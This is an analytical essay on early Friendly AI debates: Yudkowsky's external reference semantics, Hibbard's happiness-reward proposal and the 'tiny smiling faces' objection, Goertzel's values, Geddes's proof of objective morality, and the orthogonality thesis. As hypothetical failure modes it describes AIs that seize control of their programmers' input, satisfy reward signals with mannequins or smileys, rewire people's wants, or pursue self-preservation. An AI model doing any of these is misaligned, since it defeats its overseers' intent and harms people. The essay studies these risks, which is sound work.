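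Under external reference semantics, the AI treats a programmer's words as evidence about what is Friendly. If it treated them as a definition, it would resist when she learned better and tried to change them. Yudkowsky worked through the arithmetic for an AI that is 90% sure some action X is Friendly. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, X is Friendly in 90,000 and unFriendly in 10,000. He assumed that the programmer would wrongly call X unFriendly in only 9 of the 90,000, and would rightly call it unFriendly in 9,000 of the 10,000. If she types "X is unFriendly", the probability that it is unFriendly rises from 10% to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9%. One sentence from her is enough to overturn a supergoal such as driving on the left.

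The AI also has a reason to want to hear from her. If an action has a 90% chance of fitting the current description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct, then the action has an 81% chance of being Friendly (ignoring the chance that it is Friendly by luck). This uncertainty applies equally to every option, so it usually makes no difference, except when one option would cut the AI off from its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI that asks has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and one that doesn't ask has 50%. Staying open to correction is then a means to the AI's own goal, so the AI has no motive to avoid correction.

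Yudkowsky warned that calling a number a probability does not make it one. If a badly built AI lets what a programmer types determine what is Friendly, its real goal will be to control what gets typed. He also noted that the AI's trust in its programmers would come largely from their assurances. An AI that concluded from reading about human nature that there was a 0.2% chance its programmers were deluding themselves could never be more than 99.8% confident in anything they said. If it caught them deliberately lying about something basic, it might have to discard nearly everything they had told it.

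### Shaper and anchor semantics

As described so far, the AI corrects its supergoal only after the programmer notices her mistake, and a loyal Sinister might never notice it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to learn why its programmers believed what they told it. He used "shaper" for anything in a philosophy that produces goals or modifies other shapers. Some shapers are principles, such as moral equality, and others are habits of thought that people rarely put into words.

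As an example of the second kind, he imagined someone proposing that requests from people whose surnames begin with P should count for half. Most people would reject this at once because they see no reason for the exception. If the proposer then argues that such people give 90% of all mime performances, her argument is silly, but by offering it she accepts that an exception needs a reason. An AI that had learned to expect reasons for exceptions, along with the rules themselves, could predict what its programmers would say about cases they had never mentioned.

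In Yudkowsky's scheme, the AI could also correct a programmer's moral claims. It works out that she called something moral because of a shaper and a factual error, keeps the shaper, replaces the error with the truth, and draws the conclusion again. The traffic AI would find that its programmer favours the left because she values human life and believes that driving on the left prevents accidents. It would keep the value, look up the accident figures and conclude that cars should drive on the right. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check with her before acting. In the last version of his dialogue, it reasons that taking ten seconds to ask is much less bad than accidentally obliterating the Midwest.

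Sometimes people can't give their reasons. An "anchor" is an item in the AI's philosophy whose causes are not fully known, and it refers to whatever was going on in the programmer's mind when she supplied it. Suppose she insists that the AI must never close the road past the hospital and gives a reason that turns out to be false. The AI would not drop the rule straight away, because she may have had a better reason that she couldn't express. To find that reason, it could question her or reason from what it knows about people, and a superintelligence might scan her brain without harming it. Yudkowsky emphasised that an anchor refers to a physical fact, which the AI could in principle discover.

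It is hard to decide which of her reasons to keep. She may favour the left partly because it seems safer and partly because her father was a Sinister, and both would be causes of what she typed. Yudkowsky answered that shapers can be used to evaluate one another, and that people who noticed themselves reasoning from party loyalty would usually disown it. This works only if the AI already has shapers that count against such reasoning. He accepted this, and wrote that the AI would have to start out believing that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad.

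### Causal validity semantics

The AI's design may also be at fault. Suppose the Sinister programmer, without much thought, wrote code that ignores accident reports from Dexter towns. The AI would then never see the figures that could correct her belief, however well it understood her reasons.

Under causal validity semantics, the AI regards its entire goal system, including the code, as the result of a chain of causes that runs back through its programmers' intentions, and it looks for anything that interfered along the way. Yudkowsky compared this to correcting a typo. An AI means to type "friendly", but a stray cause makes it type a "q" after the first two letters. The AI deletes the "q" unless it has a specific reason to think that "frqendly" is better. He wanted the AI to treat bugs, bad designs and bits flipped by radiation the same way.

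The traffic AI would find the filter in its own code and trace it to party loyalty. It would trace the project as a whole to the programmer's wish to prevent deaths. Since the filter works against that wish, the AI would remove it, read the missing reports and move the cars to the right. Yudkowsky wanted the same kind of correction to apply to the theory itself. If the programmers came to think that causal validity semantics had been a mistake, the AI should be able to agree with them and rewrite itself without it.

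This rested on his "Rule of Derivative Validity": "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The rule explains why a stray "q" has no authority, but it also raises the question of what made the programmers' intentions valid, since they came from upbringing and evolution.

Yudkowsky did not want the answer to depend on who the programmers were. He divided each person into a layer of traits that practically all humans share, a layer of abilities that vary along a bell curve, and a personal layer of beliefs and memories. He argued that Friendliness should ultimately rest on the first two. If one superimposed everybody's shared traits, he thought, selfish preferences would mostly cancel out, because each centres on a different person, and altruistic ones would add up like the light in a laser. The programmer's loyalty to the Sinisters belongs to the personal layer, so it would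 be excluded. But the claim that altruism would add up in this way is a factual one about human beings, and he offered little evidence for it.

### With or without an objective morality

Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to cope equally easily whether or not an objective morality existed. If one existed and the AI found it, that morality would provide the ultimate source of validity that the Rule of Derivative Validity requires, and the AI could use it to correct its goals. If the AI thought an objective morality might exist but had not found it yet, it would behave Friendly in the meantime and look after its shapers, since it would know nothing specific about that morality that could give it a reason to do otherwise.

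The difficulty arises if objective morality is impossible. Applied strictly, the rule would then make everything invalid, because no chain of causes starts with anything valid. Yudkowsky replied that the rule would also invalidate any reason for applying it. The AI would have to accept that valid purposes began somewhere, for instance with human beings, even though nothing valid came before them. It would then rely on "renormalization", using its philosophy as a whole to judge each part. He thought the AI would notice and reject arbitrary additions, but admitted that he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

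He had also realised that even if there is an objective morality, a mind may need some initial content to find it. This, he wrote, had forced him to stop relying on objective morality alone. The design no longer assumes that any sufficiently intelligent mind will care about moral truth, because the programmers supply that concern as one of the shapers.

This design improves on the 1998 plan. If there is no objective morality, the AI still has human purposes to work from, and if there is one, the AI has some reason to look for it. But Fabulich's worry about spare parts still applies if the AI finds an objective morality that is bad for people. The AI would presumably follow it, and the design still does not settle whether people should be glad of that.

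### Hibbard's objection to the undefined words

Bill Hibbard's critique of May 2003 focused on the *Guidelines*, the institute's short list of recommendations drawn from *Creating Friendly AI*. Hibbard complained that they depend on words such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions", and that nobody had given these words a rigorous meaning. He had found none in *Creating Friendly AI* either. He added that only a superintelligence could apply the layered definition of Friendliness, because doing so would require knowing most of humanity very well. Until then, the AI would learn under whatever values its programmers chose.

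In the traffic example, the AI corrects its programmer by keeping her concern for life and discarding her party loyalty. This depends on the AI treating the first as valid and the second as an interference. A programmer who worked for the Sinister party could label them the other way round, and the same mechanism would work just as well. Hibbard expected this to happen. He thought corporations would build AIs for profit and governments would build them for political and military power, and that vague standards would let them.

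Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded the main point. He wrote that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete", and that a finished theory would have to consist entirely of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses and computations that the AI knows how to perform. He also agreed that the theory needed to specify how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he thought a young AI should not meddle in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said. Hibbard pointed out that an AI meant to learn what humans have in common would need access to a great many people.

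Yudkowsky rejected the argument that vagueness was dangerous because powerful people would exploit it. He thought that anyone who understood the subject well enough to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it a fair set, and that people who fought over the values without that understanding were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He mainly feared error, while Hibbard mainly feared bad intentions. Goertzel suggested that their underlying disagreement was over whether AI would arrive suddenly, from one improving system, or gradually. A gradual arrival would give governments more time to regulate AI and companies more to fight over. But Yudkowsky's assumption that competent builders would also be fair is a claim about people's characters, and he gave little reason to believe it.

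### Values from values

Durant Schoon, another list member, defended the institute's approach. He thought an AI that understood where its values came from could reconstruct them if circumstances changed or somebody tampered with them, so its values would be harder to corrupt than those "carved in stone by a programmer". Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from other values". An AI that compares sets of values needs a standard to compare them by, so it faces the same regress as a machine looking for moral truth.

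Hibbard was right about this, but Yudkowsky had already accepted it. He wrote in 2001 that people want a chain of reasoning that could persuade even a completely passive mind to be Friendly, and that without one, Friendliness is in an ultimate sense unstable. He hoped that an AI that lost all its values at once would shut down in an orderly way, because the programmers would have prepared for that. So both men thought the AI must start with values. They disagreed about whether these should be simple and precise or should include much of human moral thinking, with room for correction.

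Hibbard proposed that an AI's initial values should be simple measures of human happiness, which the AI would elaborate through learning. In his view, an AI learns through reinforcement, coming to repeat behaviour that leads to whatever its built-in values reward. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and its values become much richer as it learns about her. An AI would likewise develop a model of what makes people happy in the long run. Happiness would be both a signal in human brains and the AI's goal, so if people's values changed, the AI's would change too.

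Schoon worried that such an AI might invade people's bodies with tiny robots that keep them in chemical bliss. Hibbard replied that drugs make people happy only in the short term and that an intelligent AI would learn this. That is a fair point about existing drugs, but a superintelligence might well invent one that worked permanently.

Robin Lee Powell raised a similar objection in June 2006, that the AI could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that nobody would recognise such people as satisfied with their lives, since that involves things like love, meaningful work and good conversation, and that the AI would recognise this too. By then he had also added conditions to the proposal. The AI would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. It would also combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging,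 that gave it no motive simply to increase their number. Each condition is meant to prevent a specific disaster, but it is hard to know when the list is complete.

### Tiny smiling faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky had criticised how Hibbard's AI would measure happiness. The AI was to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, as experts on human behaviour had taught it. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy this measure. The AI would appear to work as long as it was unable to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

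Yudkowsky returned to this in 2006, in a draft chapter on AI for a book Bostrom was editing, and replaced the mannequins with smiling faces. He asked whether a network trained on human smiles would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley-face as a smile, and whether a superintelligence built on that network would tile the galaxy with such pictures. In the published chapter, which *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes alongside Hibbard's response, he answered that it might.

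Hibbard objected indignantly in a message that Yudkowsky later quoted in *Magical Categories*. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a system that recognized human expressions more accurately than any person, and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario is contradictory because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face.

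Yudkowsky replied that the AI could easily tell the pictures apart, since any two different pictures are different strings of ones and zeros, which a trivial program can detect. The problem was whether it would sort them into "good" and "bad" as its makers hoped. He recalled the story of a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but that learned instead to separate cloudy days from sunny ones. Since the examples fitted both rules, he argued, even a planet-sized network would have made the same mistake.

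In a small example of his own, an AI's training data has three human smiles marked as positive and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, marked as negative. After becoming superintelligent, the AI encounters galaxies, nanofactories and smileys. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" both fit all fifteen examples, but they classify the smileys differently. Nothing in the new data shows which rule the programmers wanted. More intelligence would help the AI see that the rules differ, but seeing this would not give it a reason to prefer one.

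Hibbard answered three days later that people agree very widely about what is human and what isn't, and that an AI would learn to classify as they do if agreement with people reinforced its learning. He had already proposed something similar in 2004, and he now rejected his 2001 paper's idea that engineers should hard-wire the recognition of emotions. He wanted the AI to keep learning from people what happiness looks like. He also complained, reasonably, that Yudkowsky kept using a particular kind of neural network as his example when Hibbard had never claimed that such networks were adequate for intelligence.

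### Recognising a smile and pursuing one

Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails because an AI can be intelligent enough to know what people mean by "happy" without having that as its goal. People who put sweetener in their coffee know that it isn't sugar, but it still tastes sweet to them. Similarly, a superintelligence might predict exactly which faces humans would call happy, and even that a galaxy of smileys would horrify them, while the part of it that assigns rewards still responds to the shape of a smile.

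Hibbard's argument does establish the more limited point that a machine able to take over a galaxy would almost certainly be able to learn what people mean by happiness, so its makers would not have to spell out every detail in advance. If they could make it pursue what people mean, its intelligence would help. Yudkowsky had relied on the same hope in 2001, when he wanted the AI to work out its programmers' intentions from their imperfect words.

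Rewarding agreement with people is a better proposal than the hard-wired one, but Yudkowsky thought it had the same flaw. If the sound of approval reinforces the AI, tiny speakers that play "Yes! Good job!" will supply it. Hibbard could say that he meant genuine agreement from actual people, and the AI would no doubt understand him. But it is hard to build an AI so that genuine agreement determines what it does, rather than the signal that normally accompanies agreement. Even genuine agreement might not be enough, since an AI could obtain it by changing the people, as in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the satisfied programmer.

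Yudkowsky showed that a system can behave well in training and still have a disastrous goal, and that greater intelligence would not by itself repair the goal, but he did not show that every system based on reinforcement must end up with such a goal. Hibbard had asked him for a general demonstration, and Yudkowsky answered that the problem was general but that he might not have time to discuss the technical disagreement at length. Since a mistake of this kind could be irreversible, the possibility is a good reason not to build Hibbard's machine as he described it, though it is weaker evidence about what such a machine would do.

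The same argument counts against *Creating Friendly AI*. An AI that learns about Friendliness from sentences its programmers type has examples that fit at least two rules, "do what they meant" and "do what gets them to type approval". External reference semantics describes an AI that has learned the first rule, but Yudkowsky had not explained how to make sure an AI would learn it. By June 2006 he seems to have agreed. Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky had surely not repudiated everything in the work. Yudkowsky replied that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a section on the value of information, which was standard anyway. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

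## Whether one morality could hold for all minds

Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to start with some values. Universalism is the claim that one morality holds for every mind. Someone who accepts it can still worry less about which values an AI starts with, because an AI with the wrong values might reason its way to the right ones. Several people on SL4 hoped for something like this, but they used words like "universal" and "objective" for at least four different claims. Most of these claims, even if true, would not help make a superintelligence safe.

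A superintelligent machine whose only supergoal is making paperclips is a good test of whether one morality could hold for all minds. Such a machine could use the roughly four grams of iron in a human body as raw material.

Moral realists claim that some moral truths are independent of all minds. A machine that kills people for their iron, indifferent to whether this is wrong, is no evidence against that claim. If the killing is wrong in the realist's sense, the machine's indifference doesn't change that, just as a goat's ignorance of arithmetic doesn't change the sum of two and two. But this moral truth wouldn't protect people from the machine, because the machine is indifferent to it.

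A different claim is that morality binds every possible mind. This could mean that the machine has a reason to spare people no matter what it wants. A Kantian would add that the machine is thinking badly if it ignores that reason, although it is hard to point to a prediction it gets wrong or a plan that fails. "Binds" could also mean that any mind that understood morality would be motivated to act on it, strongly enough to outweigh its other motives. If that were true, the machine would give up paperclips once it had thought hard enough about ethics. Yudkowsky's plan of the late 1990s depended on this last version.

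People also call a morality universal when they mean that all humans share it. Yudkowsky relied on such a claim in 2001, when he wanted to base Friendliness on traits that practically everyone has. This claim is only about humans, so it implies nothing about the paperclip machine. If true, it would still help programmers, who would not have to choose whose values to copy.

Acceptance across cultures is different again, because it concerns the rules people profess and teach. Herodotus's Greeks and Callatians both cared about honouring their dead fathers, but they accepted opposite rules for doing so. Whole populations can also agree on a mistake. Goertzel pointed out that at many times in history the great majority of people thought slavery was ethical. The paperclip machine could predict every society's moral verdicts perfectly and still use that knowledge only to make more paperclips.

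### Geddes's attempted proof

Marc Geddes's farewell post of August 2005 contains four arguments for objective morality and a fifth that combines them. He argued mainly against the idea that volition is the foundation of value.

Geddes began by asking what allows people to reason about volition. His answer was a set of laws that determine how thoughts map onto the physical states of a brain. He took these laws to be the same for all sentient beings, and therefore to form an objective core of cognition beneath volition. Since nobody could act on a volition without this core, he thought it must matter more than volition does. He concluded that value judgements really rest on "self actualization", by which he meant being aware of one's true nature and acting on it. Because one's true nature consists of the objective laws of cognition, he argued, morality is objective too.

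The early steps are plausible, since there may well be general laws that connect thoughts to brain states, and they may hold for every mind. But common laws don't give two minds common aims. The same laws of electronics govern a computer that plays chess and one that calculates a payroll. The step about importance is weaker. Nobody can enjoy a concert without oxygen, but oxygen isn't what makes the concert good. And if morality consists of acting on one's true nature, the paperclip machine already acts morally.

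The most direct attack on this kind of inference on the list came ten months before Geddes posted. Sebastian Hagen had said that his goal was whatever has objective moral relevance, and that since he didn't know what that was, his immediate aim was to get more intelligence applied to finding out. He left out the possibility that nothing has such relevance, much as Yudkowsky had in his February 1999 argument to Bostrom.

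Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that physics contains no preferences. The closest thing he could find to a preference among possible worlds was their actual probability. He wrote that expecting the structure of the universe to include a notion of what agents ought to desire was "simply a layer confusion". He allowed one exception, a universe that somebody had designed, but that would only move the question to the designer. He also thought that well-designed minds would regard an agent who really had Hagen's goal as a time bomb. If Wilson was right about physics, Geddes could not derive objective morality from objective laws of cognition without adding a moral premise.

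Geddes's second argument starts from the fact that an intelligent agent has to judge outcomes as well as predict them, so something must connect its predictions to its values. He argued that this connecting process isn't itself a volition and must follow ordered rules, which he thought would constitute an objective morality.

Decision theory's standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. Suppose the paperclip machine can choose a 90% chance of 100 paperclips or a 50% chance of 150. The first is worth 90 paperclips and the second 75, so it takes the first. A rescue service choosing between a 90% chance of saving 100 people and a 50% chance of saving 150 would make the same choice by the same calculation. The rule may be as objective as Geddes wanted, but it works equally well for people and for paperclips, so it can't give an agent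 a reason to care about people.

Geddes based his third argument on a definition of intelligence he borrowed from Wei Dai, another list member, as the ability to solve problems with limited computational resources. A mind with limited resources can't try everything. In a game that offers 30 moves in each position, there are 729 million sequences six moves long. The mind needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about which possibilities deserve attention, and Geddes held that heuristics are value judgements, as when mathematicians call a proof elegant. He then imagined turning up a mind's IQ with a knob. As the problems got more complex, he argued, the mind would rely more on heuristics, and beyond some threshold its intelligence would become indistinguishable from morality.

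He was right that intelligence involves a great deal of evaluation, but he changes the meaning of "value" halfway through his argument. Judging a line of thought promising means judging that it will help solve the problem at hand, whatever the problem is. If someone makes the paperclip machine more intelligent, it will become very good at judging which factory designs are worth considering.

The last of the four relies on physics. In 2004, the Princeton mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen proved that if experimenters have some free will, then elementary particles have some too, a result they called the free will theorem. Geddes inferred that volition is a fundamental property of nature, that morality follows from volition, and that even particles are moral agents. But Conway and Kochen used "free will" to mean only that the earlier history of the universe doesn't determine how a particle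 responds to a measurement. Such a response involves no preference. Murderers are also made of particles, so if particles carried moral principles, it would be hard to explain why those principles have so little effect.

Geddes's combined version uses the claim about particles to fill a gap in the argument about heuristics. The argument is that intelligence needs value judgements, brains make these judgements, brains consist of particles, and particles have objective moral principles, so the judgements must be objective as well. This gives no new reason to think the judgements are objective to a reader who has already rejected the claim that particles have moral principles.

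### Morality from conscious experience

Other universalists argued from subjective experience, and in November 1999 Yudkowsky was still one of them. Zeb Haradon had remarked on the Extropians list that every quark and lepton would be in the same place whether killing innocent people was moral or immoral. Yudkowsky replied that one of the strongest arguments for objective morality was the existence of qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the redness of red. He found qualia stranger than objectively existing goals would be, and he saw no reason why a universe that contained qualia could not also contain such goals. He thought the feel of pleasure might already be an example of one.

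This shows at most that objective goals are not too strange to exist. Philosophers have tried to show more. *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (Hewitt 2008), a New York University dissertation, bases a strong form of realism on the idea that some experiences are good or bad in themselves because of how they feel. For example, someone with a severe toothache doesn't seem to need a further argument that the pain is bad.

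Metaqualia, a poster on SL4, apparently thought that pleasure is what matters. The evidence is thin, because the surviving copy of Goertzel's essay lacks its list of Metaqualia's positions, but Goertzel wrote near the end that "Metaqualia's eternal orgasm" did not appeal to him much.

Suppose that pain really is bad wherever it occurs, and that we know this from feeling it. The paperclip machine may have no experiences, in which case it would lack this evidence. It could learn that humans scream and avoid hot stoves without knowing what pain feels like, just as a colour-blind physicist could know everything about wavelengths without seeing the colours. So a morality of this kind could be true of all minds that feel, and some very intelligent minds could still be unable to discover it.

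Wilson raised a related worry about people who might want to upgrade themselves. He thought that a human without qualia would lose her empathy. Given enough computing power, she could still model what other people were going through, but their feelings would no longer be linked to hers. Wilson considered this a huge issue because most abstract morality grew out of practical morality, which depends on empathy. He was not a moral realist, and thought morality exists because agents have conflicting goals and need some way to decide whose will takes priority. But he also expected minds without subjective experience to think more efficiently, which is awkward for anyone who expects moral insight to increase with raw intelligence.

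The hope of grounding a friendly AI in the real nature of experience and value outlasted the list. *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, a later forum essay, states that a good outcome would require finding "the true ontology", finding the true morality, and winning the race to build the intelligence.

### Goertzel's joy, growth and choice

Goertzel did not think anyone could prove a morality. In his February 2004 essay, he argued that reasoning can test a rule against a system of ethics, and the system against some broader principle, but that the broadest principle has to come from a choice that isn't rational. He chose "Voluntary Joyous Growth", which he built up in stages.

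He started with the principle that an AI should maximise the total happiness in the cosmos. But the happiest possible universe might be a single unending wave of pleasure with no minds or lives in it, so he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Humans are far from maximally happy and take up matter that more joyful beings could use, and he admitted that under these two principles we would be "basically begging to be transcended". So he added choice, which meant the AI would also value sentient beings' freedom to decide their own futures, even if they choose misery or stagnation.

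But the AI has to weigh choice against happiness and growth. Suppose, with invented scores, that leaving a group of humans alone yields 2 for happiness, 1 for growth and 5 for choice, while replacing them with better minds yields 6, 6 and 0. With equal weights, replacing them scores higher, 12 to 8. If choice counts double, leaving them alone scores higher, 13 to 12. Goertzel gave no weights. He considered putting choice first and letting happiness and growth decide only when wills conflict, but he disliked the possibility that everyone might spend eternity in private video games. When two beings' wills did conflict, he would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth overall, so an ordinary human would probably lose most disputes with a superintelligence.

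Goertzel suggested that joy, growth and choice are "universal attractors", which turn up in many complex systems in many circumstances. In mathematics, an attractor is a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points. Life on Earth has produced creatures with stronger wills than trilobites had and, he thought, a greater capacity for joy. He thought moderate compassion was an attractor too, because members of a small tribe benefit from keeping their neighbours alive, but he found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a society as large as modern America.

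An AI that keeps rewriting itself might lose its original goals. Goertzel felt strongly that abstract principles would be more likely to survive this rewriting than specific rules such as "Don't kill humans", or than the complicated human moral feelings that Yudkowsky wanted to preserve. He presented this as a guess that experiments with simple self-modifying AIs could confirm or refute.

But a goal can be hard to lose without being good. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is short and abstract enough to survive any number of rewrites. Goertzel conceded nearly as much when he discussed AIs that grab all the power they can. He thought such an AI was unlikely unless somebody programmed it to lust for power, but that the lust would then probably persist, because it is also simple and abstract. He also admitted that universal attractors might contradict one another, and he left open which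 would win. So the programmers would still be choosing between joy and paperclips, on the non-rational grounds that Goertzel had described at the start.

Goertzel remarked that his principle suited modern urban America, with its emphasis on individual choice, progress and pleasure, better than it suited Arabia, China or the Mbuti, and he acknowledged that he was projecting his culture onto the future. The principle is therefore not universal in the sense of being accepted across cultures, and it does not guarantee human survival. Goertzel wrote that a legacy of voluntary joyous growth mattered more than whether the human race lasted for millions of years, and he speculated, admittedly to provoke, about the beauty of a species knowing when to end itself. In practice he wanted to proceed cautiously, and he said that he would never act against his own species.

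Rafal Smigrodzki, another list member, tried to do without any favoured goals. In *RE: Ethical theories* (Smigrodzki, 2004), he modelled ethics on science. A good research programme produces conjectures that come true, and a good ethical programme would similarly produce rules that people will accept. He called this "predictive ethics" and said it was partly what led him to reject objective ethics. Rules would also be selected by "the universe itself", since some could fail because the people who followed them died out.

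The paperclip machine does well by this standard. Once it has killed everybody who objects, the only rule anyone accepts is to make paperclips, and that acceptance is wide and stable. Goertzel tried to repair the idea by requiring that a community of increasingly intelligent and self-aware minds accept the rules, which made it very similar to his own principle. Smigrodzki then proposed an even more abstract version, that rules should achieve the goals stated in them. Goertzel objected that a system acceptable only to psychopaths could satisfy this. The paperclip machine would also satisfy it, and would not need to kill those who object to do so.

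### Morality as a fixed computation

By 2008 Yudkowsky had his own view of what "right" means, and his readers disagreed about whether it was moral realism. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had asked whether, on Yudkowsky's view, "I should do X" meant "I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed".

Yudkowsky said that no single morality could hold for all minds, and explained why with an AI whose goal is "Do what I want". In his example, 20 units of something the programmer weakly wants score 20, and 30 units of something he strongly wants score 60. If what he wants now is hard to get, the AI can score higher by altering him so that he strongly wants something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then supplying it. Nobody would call that a good future, since people do not think a thing becomes right just because somebody has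 come to want it.

Yudkowsky compared human moral thought to a calculator that computes what 2 + 3 is and can get the answer wrong. He contrasted this with a calculator that computes what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. He argued that people thinking about morality are trying to answer a fixed question, something like how to save people from harm, how everybody can have more fun, and many other things that nobody can fully write down. "Right" means whatever answers that question. On this view, if a pill made all humans enjoy murder, they would start asking a different question, and murder would still be wrong.

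Ord pressed Yudkowsky with a simplified case in which Mary values only her own pleasure, but certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's. Ord asked which of these was her fixed question. Yudkowsky answered that it includes both her present concern and her readiness to respond to those arguments, so her "should" refers to what the arguments would lead her to value. He considered it legitimate for her to change by learning a fact but not through a drug, though he conceded that this distinction is itself a moral judgement. He also conceded that hearing valid arguments in a different order might lead a person to different values.

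Tom McCabe, a reader, objected to keeping present standards. After another commenter said he would not take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously, McCabe asked whether someone born in 1800 would have been entitled to dismiss the arguments against slavery in the same way. Yudkowsky's distinction is a fair answer. The arguments against slavery appealed to concerns that people in 1800 already had, whereas a pill would bypass them. Yudkowsky said that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilization but still share a moral frame of reference with it, which a paperclip maximiser does not.

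Allan Crossman argued that Yudkowsky's view was still relativism. He accepted that there are objective facts about what answers a given person's question, but argued that no question could be shown to be more correct than another except by the questions' own standards. A commenter defending Yudkowsky replied that a relativist could hardly call a paperclip maximiser an abomination, and that he was prepared to do so.

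Much of this disagreement is over which universal claim realism has to include. On Yudkowsky's account, killing people for their iron is wrong whatever anyone comes to want, and would have been wrong even if humans had evolved to enjoy it, so in that respect moral truth is independent of what people think or feel. But the paperclip machine calculates how to make more paperclips, it can be as correct about that as people are about morality, and no standard outside both favours the human question. Crossman was right that most realists want more than Yudkowsky's account provides. Someone who needs morality to bind the machine will find the account no better than relativism, though it does rule out the relativist's idea that a society can make something right by approving of it.

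The account also assumes that humans ask roughly the same question. Yudkowsky relied here on the claim that all humans share a morality, but he was cautious about it. He said that nothing guarantees people's values would converge, even after they had heard all the arguments.

By 2008, Yudkowsky was defending a view much closer to that of someone who had argued with him on the Extropians list in December 1998. His opponent had said that human morality might well be an arbitrary effect of evolution, but that this didn't matter, since one could call the laws of physics arbitrary too. At the time, Yudkowsky had wanted to leave such matters to the superintelligences.

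### The orthogonality thesis

The claim that moral truth would motivate any mind that understood it matters most for safety, and Bostrom (2012) gave the standard argument against relying on it. *The Superintelligent Will* defended the orthogonality thesis, presenting intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. For example, one such mind might do nothing but count the grains of sand on Boracay.

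Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition avoids many objections. The philosopher Derek Parfit, for example, had described a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom did not dispute it, but the man could still be a superb planner and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

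Hume thought that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If he was right, no moral discovery could by itself change what a machine pursues. Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might even work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing one could call a belief or a desire. The thesis is therefore compatible with moral realism, and even with moral truths that necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them, as long as a machine can plan brilliantly without fully understanding them.

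In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky stated the thesis more strongly, including the claim that "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and assumed, wrongly, that the rest of the statement meant roughly the same. An internalist could accept Bostrom's thesis and share Yudkowsky's worry about unfriendly AI without giving up her view of moral judgement.

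Bostrom also acknowledged limits to the thesis. A very simple system could not hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how easy they would be to build or which ones people are likely to build, although Bostrom thought a paperclip maximiser would be easier to make than a machine with human values.

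This leaves room for someone like Goertzel, who can grant that a paperclip superintelligence is possible and doubt that anyone will ever meet one. He was still arguing along these lines in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser claimed that a superhuman AI would almost certainly optimise the world for something other than what humans want. An AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, would simply be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary. Bostrom had argued that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in existence, and he called these subgoals convergent. Goertzel complained that Muehlhauser was assuming much stronger convergence than Bostrom had defined. Goertzel had a point, because "almost certainly"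 needs evidence about how people will actually build AIs, which the orthogonality thesis does not provide.

### The realist's reply

Moral realists today have a more careful version of what Geddes was trying to say. Humans evolved intelligence because it helped them survive, then used it to discover things that had never helped anyone survive, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Realists think people discovered moral truths in the same way. As evidence they cite principles with no obvious survival value, such as that where a person lives doesn't affect how much she matters, or that if health is better than wealth, and wealth better than fame, health must also be better than fame. If people's moral beliefs came directly from evolution, one would expect more of them to be about having children.

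Realists also answer the objection that moral facts would be too strange to exist in a physical world. It seems to be a fact that believing something merely because one likes the idea is unreasonable, and that fact isn't physical either. Anyone who rejects moral facts because they are strange should apparently also reject facts about what it is reasonable to believe, and then she has no grounds for calling realism unreasonable.

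This is a serious argument for moral truths that don't depend on minds, but it is less reassuring about the paperclip machine. The principles that realists cite are formal, and the machine could accept them too. It wants to rank its options consistently, since otherwise it would waste wire switching back and forth between them, and it values a paperclip in another galaxy as much as one nearby. It can follow these principles without caring about people. It lacks the belief that suffering matters, which evolution could quite easily have given humans.

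The comparison with rules of evidence has a similar limit. Whatever these rules rest on, the machine has a use for them because accurate beliefs help it make more paperclips, but it has no such use for kindness. A realist can object that usefulness doesn't fully explain the rules. Every emerald that anyone has examined fits both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are green until 2100 and blue after that", yet whatever one's goals are, it seems unreasonable to believe the second. If a mind can recognise that without appealing to its goals, perhaps it could recognise moral reasons as well. Even if it could, it might not act on them, and the regress objection to a machine that has to test its own moral discoveries still applies.

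### Telling the machine to do what is right

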